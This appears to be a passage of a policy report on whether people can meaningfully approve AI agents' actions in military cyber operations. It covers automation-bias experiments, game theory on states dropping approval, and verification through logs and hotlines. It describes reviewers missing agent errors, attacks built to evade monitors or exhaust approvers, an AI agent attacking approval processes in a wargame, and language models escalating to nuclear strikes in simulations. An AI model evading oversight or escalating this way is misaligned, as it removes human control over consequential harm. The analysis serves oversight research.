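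Standing rules are a civilian version of pre-authorised limits, but most of the rules in Yan's experiment did not limit anything, so their result is weaker evidence against setting military limits in advance than it appears. Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which only postponed the decision. When the assistant asked about an unauthorised action, they approved it in 133 of 199 cases. "Allow" and "never" rules covered 46 unauthorised actions and blocked 31 of them. For private data, "never" would have blocked every unauthorised action without hindering the task, yet only 10 of the 35 participants chose it.

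People chose their own rules, and cautious people may have chosen "never" more often, so this does not prove that firm rules work better. It still suggests a weakness in an order such as "ask me before entering any medical system". If the colonel already knows that the software should never enter one, forbidding it would be safer than relying on the colonel to refuse a request at four in the morning.

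Errors are harder to catch when nothing appears to have gone wrong. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks with an AI agent. The agent's code was sometimes correct, sometimes failed visibly, and sometimes contained a defect that passed the available checks. Participants readily noticed the visible failures but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident, because they ran general checks that could not have revealed the problem, or found evidence of it and misread it. Similarly, in a cyber operation, the software's entry into a hospital computer might appear in the log as another successful login.

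The request may also give a reviewer too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of agents damaging users' files and finds that human review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to avoid hundreds of requests per session. In 31, the request was uninformative, typically because it showed a command without explaining what it would do to the files. Similarly, an officer who sees only a script's name and a machine's number cannot tell from the request what the script would do to the machine.

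*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes a conflict for supervisors, who want the agent to finish its task but must also look for reasons to stop it. For example, a colonel supervising a cyber operation wants the servers off before an air raid, and each refusal to approve the agent's actions makes that less likely.

### What improves supervision

Teaching supervisors about automation bias can make them less likely to follow wrong recommendations. Skitka ran a second simulator experiment with 144 students, some working alone and some in pairs. Students with ordinary training followed an average of 3.84 of the aid's six wrong recommendations. Those who had learned about automation bias and how to guard against it followed 2.59, about a third fewer, but they were no better at noticing events that the aid had failed to announce.

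The other measures in that experiment made no significant difference. Skitka told some students that they must verify every recommendation, and added the word "Verify" to the recommendations that half of them received. Adding a second student did not help either, which suggests that requiring another signature may not fix a weak approval process. But the second student also had 75 multiplication problems to do, so the experiment did not test a partner whose only job was to check.

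None of these experiments tested a rule requiring approvers to give a reason. The closest evidence comes from Mosier, Skitka and Heers, who told some airline pilots in a simulator that they would have to answer for their performance. This had no significant effect. Pilots who already felt accountable double-checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but requiring a written reason may not make people feel accountable if they don't already.

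Fewer, better-chosen approvals look more promising. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a comparison of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate when they worked alone. To reach 76 per cent reliability, people had to review 39.2 per cent of the first system's work but only 29.6 per cent of the second's. The second system needed about a quarter less review, presumably because it was better at identifying its own doubtful cases.

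Reducing the number of requests does not necessarily save time. Yan's standing rules cut requests from 18 to about 11, but setting the rules also took time. Total time fell by only 13 seconds, which could be chance. The saving would probably grow over a longer operation, since people would set the rules only once.

People also seem to pay more attention to a plan than to a single step. Anthropic's customers reject 39 per cent of the plans its agent presents but only 3 per cent of its requests to run a command. They may reject many plans because they want something different, not because they see a danger, so the figure is better evidence of attention than of good judgement. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists reviewing plans among the alternatives to approving each action, along with warnings about irreversible steps and agents that report their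 own uncertainty. The colonel would then review the proposed route through the network and the shutdown, and the software would pause if it had to leave the route.

Less evidence exists on whether it helps to show supervisors how uncertain an AI is. The cadets adjusted to a simple description of how well tested their adviser was, but the civilians did not, so people may need training to use such information. *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage* (2026) proposes signals that would show security analysts how far to trust an alert. It reports only simulation results and describes a trial with 25 students and 15 practitioners as future work.

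A clearer display can also make people more confident without making them more accurate. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), researchers at Microsoft redesigned the screen on which people follow an agent's work. Users found errors faster and felt more confident, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Supervision can still help. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people who supervised an agent on the web were less likely to fall for manipulative designs, such as hidden terms, in 14 of 16 tasks. However, they had to follow the agent's written plan and its actions at the same time, which increased their mental load and narrowed their attention.

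### From test subjects to cyber operators

Few of the people in these experiments resembled a serving cyber operator. Most were students, members of the public or paid testers, and they worked for minutes or perhaps an hour or two. The cadets were future officers, but their task was to identify aircraft. A trained operator who knows the tools and is accountable for the result could do considerably better. But that operator might also have to stay alert through a ten-hour intrusion, and Anthropic's testers were already doing much worse after 50 requests.

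None of the experiments included an enemy trying to deceive the supervisor. The errors were either accidental or planted by researchers for people to find. According to the Singapore document, researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks that tire reviewers with requests or show them harmless-looking summaries. An enemy administrator who understood how the colonel's approvals worked could set up dozens of unfamiliar but harmless machines, each triggering a request before the software reached a machine that mattered.

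### Comparing whole systems

Defenders of automation can reply that people also make mistakes on their own, so it is fairer to compare how they perform overall with and without machines. Skitka's results support this argument. Students with the faulty aid responded correctly to 88.67 of the 100 events on average, against 83.68 for students without it, so the aid prevented more errors than it caused. Overruling a machine can also be fatal. In 1988, the American warship USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew rejected the identification.

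Anthropic's experiment provides stronger evidence of this. Its automatic check blocked 937 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, and the testers caught only six of the 116 it missed. Adding a human approver to the automatic check would therefore have raised the share blocked from 89.0 to 89.6 per cent. If military reviewers added as little, requiring human approval of every action would stop almost none of the dangerous actions that an automatic check missed.

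This is a good reason to automate many routine checks, especially in defence, but a weaker reason to remove people from decisions about an attack. Skitka's totals count every event equally, even though a wrong shutdown at a hospital matters far more than a failed password. An enemy may also be able to find a machine's errors and exploit them repeatedly. After improvements, Anthropic's check still missed 7 per cent of the attacks that Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, designed to get past it. Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to working systems.

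Army Cyber Command's governance board could test different ways of dividing work between people and software on a training network before it releases a task to an agent. It would need to run the same operations with people alone, with software alone, with a person approving every step, and with a person approving only the plan and the final effect. A team playing the enemy would need to try to mislead both the software and its supervisors, and the board would need to count damage to the wrong machines as well as successful missions.

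## Whether declarations restrain states

Even if such tests supported human approval, a government would still have to keep requiring it in a crisis, against a rival that might have dropped it to act faster. Whether a declaration can keep both sides to that requirement depends on what each would gain by cheating and whether the other would find out.

### The incentive to remove approval

The table models the problem as a game between two states, A and B. Each chooses whether to keep or remove human approval of its cyber operations. The payoffs are invented. Each cell lists A's payoff first, and higher numbers are better.

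| | B keeps approval | B removes approval |
|---|---|---|
| **A keeps approval** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A removes approval** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 without escalation; −10, −10 with it |

If only one state removes human approval, it gets a payoff of 4 because it acts before the other can respond. If both remove it, neither is faster, and their automated strikes and counterstrikes may escalate before anyone can stop them. Each state's expected payoff is then 2(1 − *p*) − 10*p*, or 2 − 12*p*, where *p* is the probability of escalation.

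If B keeps approval, A does better by removing it. If B removes it, A gets 1 by keeping approval and 2 − 12*p* by removing it, so removal is better as long as *p* is below one in twelve. At 5 per cent, the states are in a prisoner's dilemma. Both remove approval whatever they expect of each other, and each gets 1.4 instead of the 3 it would get if both kept approval.

At 20 per cent the game changes to chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. If both states remove approval, each expects a payoff of −0.4, so A wants to remove it only if B keeps it. B's promise to keep approval can then backfire, because A does better by removing its own once it is more than about 58 per cent sure that B will keep the promise.

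Rivals also face this choice repeatedly. Suppose the risk is 5 per cent and A can see what B does. If B removed human approval, A could do the same the next year, so B would gain 1 for one year and then lose 1.6 every year after that. In cyberspace, A probably can't see whether B has removed approval, so B could keep gaining 1 every year, and A has to suspect that B is already doing so.

The calculation is different if human approval also protects a state from its own software. Let *e* be the average loss from the errors that approval prevents. A state that removes approval loses *e*, so if *e* is greater than 1, keeping approval is better whatever the other side does. Such a state needs no verification and hardly needs a declaration. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) supports this view for autonomous weapons, arguing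 that unreliability in unfamiliar surroundings and weaker oversight threaten military effectiveness. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) points out that adversaries can manipulate AI models, and concludes that it would be unwise to give the models too much authority.

But *e* depends on whether the approver catches anything. In Anthropic's experiment, people caught almost none of the dangerous commands that the automatic check had missed, so *e* may be close to zero for routine steps. It is probably much larger for the choice of target and the final shutdown, when the colonel has time to think and may have information that the software lacks. States therefore have a much stronger selfish reason to keep approval at those points than for every password.

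### What wargames add

The payoff table assumes that automation on both sides makes escalation more likely. Nobody has observed a war between two automated cyber forces, so most of the evidence for this comes from wargames.

*Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, describes a wargame set in a future East Asian conflict. China, the United States and American allies all had large numbers of autonomous systems. An article for Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation recounts the moves. On its AI's instructions, China sent a single destroyer to blockade a single Japanese port, and the American side could see no point in it. When the blockade failed, China began unrestricted submarine operations, sank an unmanned Japanese cargo ship, and then shot down unmanned aircraft hunting its submarines. The United States and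 Japan sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first loss of life, and China replied with a full-scale missile attack on their fleets.

China had left many decisions to machines, while the United States and Japan had kept most with people. The two allies escalated less but lost the initiative, much like the state that gets 1 in the table while its rival gets 4. RAND also found that the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation.

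A single game can't separate the causes. China also had more people aboard its vessels, so its losses gave it a stronger reason to retaliate. The blockade confused the Americans because they could not tell what the AI was trying to achieve, and they would have had the same problem with a slow machine.

Players in the RAND game also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. This makes sense in a game of chicken, where a driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. Payne (2026), in *AI Arms and Influence*, cites experimental work suggesting that nuclear threats backed by automated systems may be more credible because automation reduces human control. A government might therefore want its rival to doubt its promise of human control.

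Payne's own study had three language models play rival nuclear-armed leaders in 21 games. Each turn, both models predicted the other's move, then chose a public signal and a private action without seeing the other's choices. Sometimes the program replaced an action with a more escalatory one. Only the model whose action was replaced could tell it was an accident, much as only one government might know that its cyber tool had strayed. No model chose to give way or withdraw, though some reduced the level of violence. One that was passive in open-ended games became willing to launch a strategic nuclear attack when it faced defeat at a deadline.

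Other results suggest that the design of the game matters a great deal. *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?* (League and Dawson, 2026) notes that Payne found tactical nuclear use in 95 per cent of simulations. In League and Dawson's own game, two nuclear-armed states with a border dispute resolved the crisis, even after one received extra nuclear weapons. Nuclear war followed only when that state was told to settle the dispute on its own terms. League and Dawson ran each version only a few times, and their models wrote their own moves, whereas Payne's chose from a menu, so they can't tell which difference mattered. If the objective mattered, military users should be concerned, because commanders always give the software an objective.

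Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 107 national security experts in a fictional US–China crisis. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive. A policy brief from Stanford's AI research institute, HAI, reported some form of escalation in all five models tested. The worst was the only one not trained on human feedback. Developers have since released much stronger models. More importantly for declarations, none of these studies tested whether a person who had to approve the model's moves would have stopped the escalation.

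Cyber wargames are closer to the subject but leave the same gap. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) reports on a game with 580 players in which cyber operations could affect nuclear forces. Fear of weaknesses in their own command networks did not push players into striking first, but it encouraged some to delegate or automate decisions in advance. In a July 2026 wargame, members of two congressional committees defended American transport networks against an AI agent trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 Chinese cyber operations. CSIS's *Red Kraken* reports that by the third move the agent was attacking both the data behind the defenders' decisions and their human approval processes.

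### The record of the 2015 norms

Governments have already tried voluntary rules for cyberspace. In 2015 experts from 20 states, including the United States, China, Russia, Britain, France and Japan, agreed on eleven norms at the UN. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure.

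On 23 December 2015, the General Assembly called on all states to be guided by the experts' report. The same day, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. American prosecutors later charged Russian military intelligence officers with carrying out that attack and releasing the NotPetya malware. The United States and Britain blamed North Korea for the WannaCry malware that disrupted British hospitals in 2017. Western governments blamed Russia for disabling satellite modems across Europe as it invaded Ukraine in 2022. Russia and North Korea have denied such accusations.

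The norm does not clearly prohibit states from planting code in infrastructure for later use, because dormant code does no damage. American officials believe that a Chinese group, Volt Typhoon, entered energy, water and transport systems to prepare for disruption in a crisis, which China denies. CSIS treats that operation as a precedent for its game. The *New York Times* reported in 2019 that the United States had placed code in Russia's electricity grid, which Trump denied.

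The norms have had some use as grounds for complaint. After a cyberattack shut down Albanian government services in 2022, Albania broke off relations with Iran, which it held responsible. The White House, supporting Albania, cited the norm against damaging infrastructure that serves the public. All UN members had reaffirmed the norms a year earlier. Several governments have apparently broken the norms when they had a strong enough reason. The norms may still have prevented other attacks, but nobody can count the ones that governments considered and then dropped.

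Xi and Barack Obama made a narrower promise in September 2015, that neither government would conduct or knowingly support cyber theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye reported in 2016 that intrusions by suspected Chinese groups had fallen sharply. But the fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the promise, and by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking it. Companies could sometimes discover a theft, and the American government could punish it. It had charged five Chinese officers in 2014 and was threatening sanctions before the two leaders met.

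A state considering cheating compares its gain of 1 in the payoff table with the penalty multiplied by the chance of discovery. If rivals have a one in ten chance of discovering the violation, a penalty above 10 would deter it. No penalty is large enough if rivals have no chance of discovering it.

### How air defence lowered the standard

Human control can also decline without anyone breaking a promise. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) studied air defence systems, which at least 89 militaries use to detect and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. They catalogued the automated features of 28 systems and examined failures that brought down civilian airliners or friendly aircraft, including the Vincennes incident and the Patriot battery's mistakes.

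Bode and Watts found that designers had gradually handed more tasks to the machines, and that operators had moved from active control to passive supervision. Operators had less to do, but their remaining task was extremely difficult. They had to notice a rare error in a complex system within seconds, after long periods in which the system was right. Specialists recognised the problem and armed forces changed some tactics, but they did not reconsider whether to keep adding automation. Bode and Watts argue that this practice created an unspoken norm by making a reduced human role seem appropriate. No government announced the norm, which developed alongside the diplomatic debate on meaningful human control.

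Their evidence is qualitative, and they chose cases that ended badly, so it does not show how often operators prevented a disaster or how many lives faster defences saved. They published the work with Drone Wars UK, a campaign group, and support new law on autonomous weapons. Still, the mechanism does not depend on the failure rate. Each new function can look reasonable compared with the previous one, even if nobody would have accepted all of them at once.

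Army Cyber Command's task-by-task release of its agents could follow the same path. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, told a Washington conference in October 2026 that the service "can't shy away from fully embracing the technology because of potential fears", MeriTalk reported. A promise of human "involvement" would not stop the standard from slipping, because an officer who passively watches a screen is involved. Britain's "context-appropriate" standard would not stop it either, whatever ministers decide about letting AI choose targets.

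### Why nobody can see an approval

Inspectors can count missile silos in satellite photographs, but an enemy can't observe whether a colonel approved a cyber operation. The same commands reach the server whether the colonel spent half an hour on the decision or the software made it alone.

Response speed is weak evidence of whether a human is approving a cyber operation's actions. If an intruder answers every defensive move within a tenth of a second, nobody is approving each reply. Slow replies don't show that a person is involved, since software can be made to wait. Anthropic could see where people stepped into the GTG-1002 campaign only because the group was using Anthropic's own service. If a cyber force runs its own model, no outside provider can observe its operations in this way.

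Inspecting the software would not prove that a state keeps its promise either, because an operator could switch off the approval step after the inspectors left. The inspectors might also learn which flaws the software exploits, which would ruin it as a weapon. A promise is easier to verify when it concerns something the victim can detect. For example, investigators may eventually find out that foreign code shut down a hospital, even if they never learn who approved the attack.

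### Records, notifications and hotlines

Tamper-evident records could help a state prove afterwards that a person had approved an operation. Each time an officer approved an action, the system would add an entry with the time, the request, the officer's digital signature and a short code calculated from the previous entry. Altering an old entry would make every later code wrong. If the state sent the latest code to a neutral body every day, it could not rewrite the log later without creating a mismatch with the codes that body held. The codes would reveal nothing about the operations, and sending them on a fixed daily schedule would avoid revealing when an operation had started.

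After an incident, the state could open the relevant entries to investigators, who could confirm that the log had not changed. They could not confirm that it was complete, because a cyber force could run a second operation outside the system. Nor could they tell whether the colonel had read the request or had left the signing key in a machine that approved everything. The state would also choose when to open the log, and would probably do so only when that helped its case. Such records are therefore more useful inside a government, where a military inspector or a court can demand all of them and question the colonel.

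Notification is meant for operations that nobody intended, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Just Security, an American law and policy journal, considers it inevitable that states or others will also deploy AI agents for offensive operations on purpose. That makes a claim of accident harder to believe, because a government that ordered an attack can, without giving anything up, send the same message as one whose software escaped.

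It would be more convincing if it came with help that a deliberate attacker would not want to give. The colonel's government could identify the machines its software had entered, explain how to remove the software, and hand over any working stop command. Doing so would give up its access and expose its methods, so a state would do this only if it cared more about preventing retaliation than about keeping the operation. The state would also have to discover the problem first, which took OpenAI 54 days in the Medicare case.

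Hotlines have a better record than most cyber rules. According to War on the Rocks, Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. The two governments extended their risk reduction centres to cyber crises in 2013. On 31 October 2016, Obama used the hotline to warn Putin about cyber interference in the American election. American intelligence agencies had already publicly accused Russia by then, so Obama was giving a clear warning about a slow campaign rather than asking urgently about an attack in progress.

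The American and Chinese armed forces have a hotline too, but Chinese officials refused to answer calls during the spy balloon incident of February 2023. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* quotes Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University, who explains that no Chinese official wants to talk to the United States until top leaders have settled on a response, which "may take days if not longer". A hotline for AI incidents would need officers with permission to say at once that their government was investigating, which new equipment would not give them.

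### Minutes to decide who is responsible

The same Reuters article describes proposals that Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University published in September 2026 in Brookings' *Advancing human control of military AI*. Both take part in a US–China dialogue on AI and security that Brookings and Tsinghua University have convened since 2019. The dialogue's experts worry that AI could disrupt one country's nuclear command network or start a cyber operation against its forces, leaving its leaders only minutes to work out whether the rival government was responsible.

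Sisson proposes that only humans should have authority to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's nuclear command systems or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang wants explicit red lines against AI deciding to use nuclear weapons or attacking nuclear command systems by itself, along with protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He also wants a dedicated military hotline and a shared definition of meaningful human control, so that the two countries cannot use the same words for different amounts of autonomy. Neither government has publicly endorsed the plan.

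These proposals are far more specific than the Shenzhen understanding because they name targets, which an officer can check against a list. Verification remains difficult because the victim can detect an attack on its command network but can't tell whether a human started it. A mutual promise not to attack such networks at all would be easier to monitor. A promise not to enter them, even to copy files, would be easier still, since defenders can't tell spying from preparation for an attack and would no longer need to. But both sides would lose intelligence that they probably value highly, so they are unlikely to accept it.

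*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of RAND exercises that showed how much a state's response depends on identifying the attacker. Four groups, most of which included current or former officials, considered a scenario in which a cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles. If China was responsible, they considered the attack an act of war and wanted to pre-empt Chinese moves elsewhere, including in the Taiwan Strait. If a rogue AI agent was responsible, they wanted rapid cooperation with China to lock down networks. They could not do both, and they did not know who was behind the attack. In the scenario, confirmation that AI agents were responsible arrived a week later, far too late for a decision that had to be made in minutes. The groups discussed their options for two hours without an opponent who reacted, so the exercises are weak evidence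 of what a president would actually do.

The participants identified measures that made sense whoever was responsible, such as better protecting military communications and isolating suspect data centres. A government could let software take similar protective steps on its own networks immediately, while people work out who attacked. It could also refuse to automate any counterstrike, which would prevent the sequence Jiang fears most, in which one side's automatic defence looks like an attack and the other side retaliates before understanding it. A state can make this choice alone, but it has to accept that it may be attacked again before it retaliates.

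### Vague promises and their uses

Sceptics have the stronger argument that declarations do not directly restrain states. A government cannot clearly break a rule that humans should be "involved" if one order at the start counts as involvement, and a rival could not prove a violation anyway. A vague promise may even do harm if it reassures one side while the other automates, or if leaders treat the subject as settled.

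Defenders of declarations can point to slower effects. An article in War on the Rocks argues that departures from shared expectations can serve as an early warning. In 2023, the year after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Russia announced that it would stop sharing data about its forces under a European military transparency agreement, the Vienna Document. Other states could see that it had stopped. Outsiders cannot watch humans give approvals, so the equivalent warning for human control would be a government withdrawing its published policy or no longer attending talks.

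Declarations can also influence what armed forces buy. An approval step is easier to design into software from the start than to add later, and a procurement official who wants one can cite the minister's promise when a contractor objects to the cost. But a promise of human "involvement" doesn't tell engineers which actions the software must hold for approval, who may release them, or what happens if no answer comes. No public case shows a state redesigning a cyber weapon because of a declaration, though secrecy would hide most such cases.

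The claim that declarations give officers grounds to refuse orders needs a similar qualification. Soldiers may refuse an unlawful order, but contradicting a political declaration does not by itself make an order unlawful, and an officer who refuses it could face a court martial. Officers have firmer grounds if the government writes its promise into a binding regulation. Suppose a general tells a colonel to let the software choose and disable any server it finds. If only the Shenzhen statement applies, the colonel can object but probably has to obey. If a regulation requires a named officer to approve every new target, the colonel can ask for that approval or for a written waiver signed by the general.
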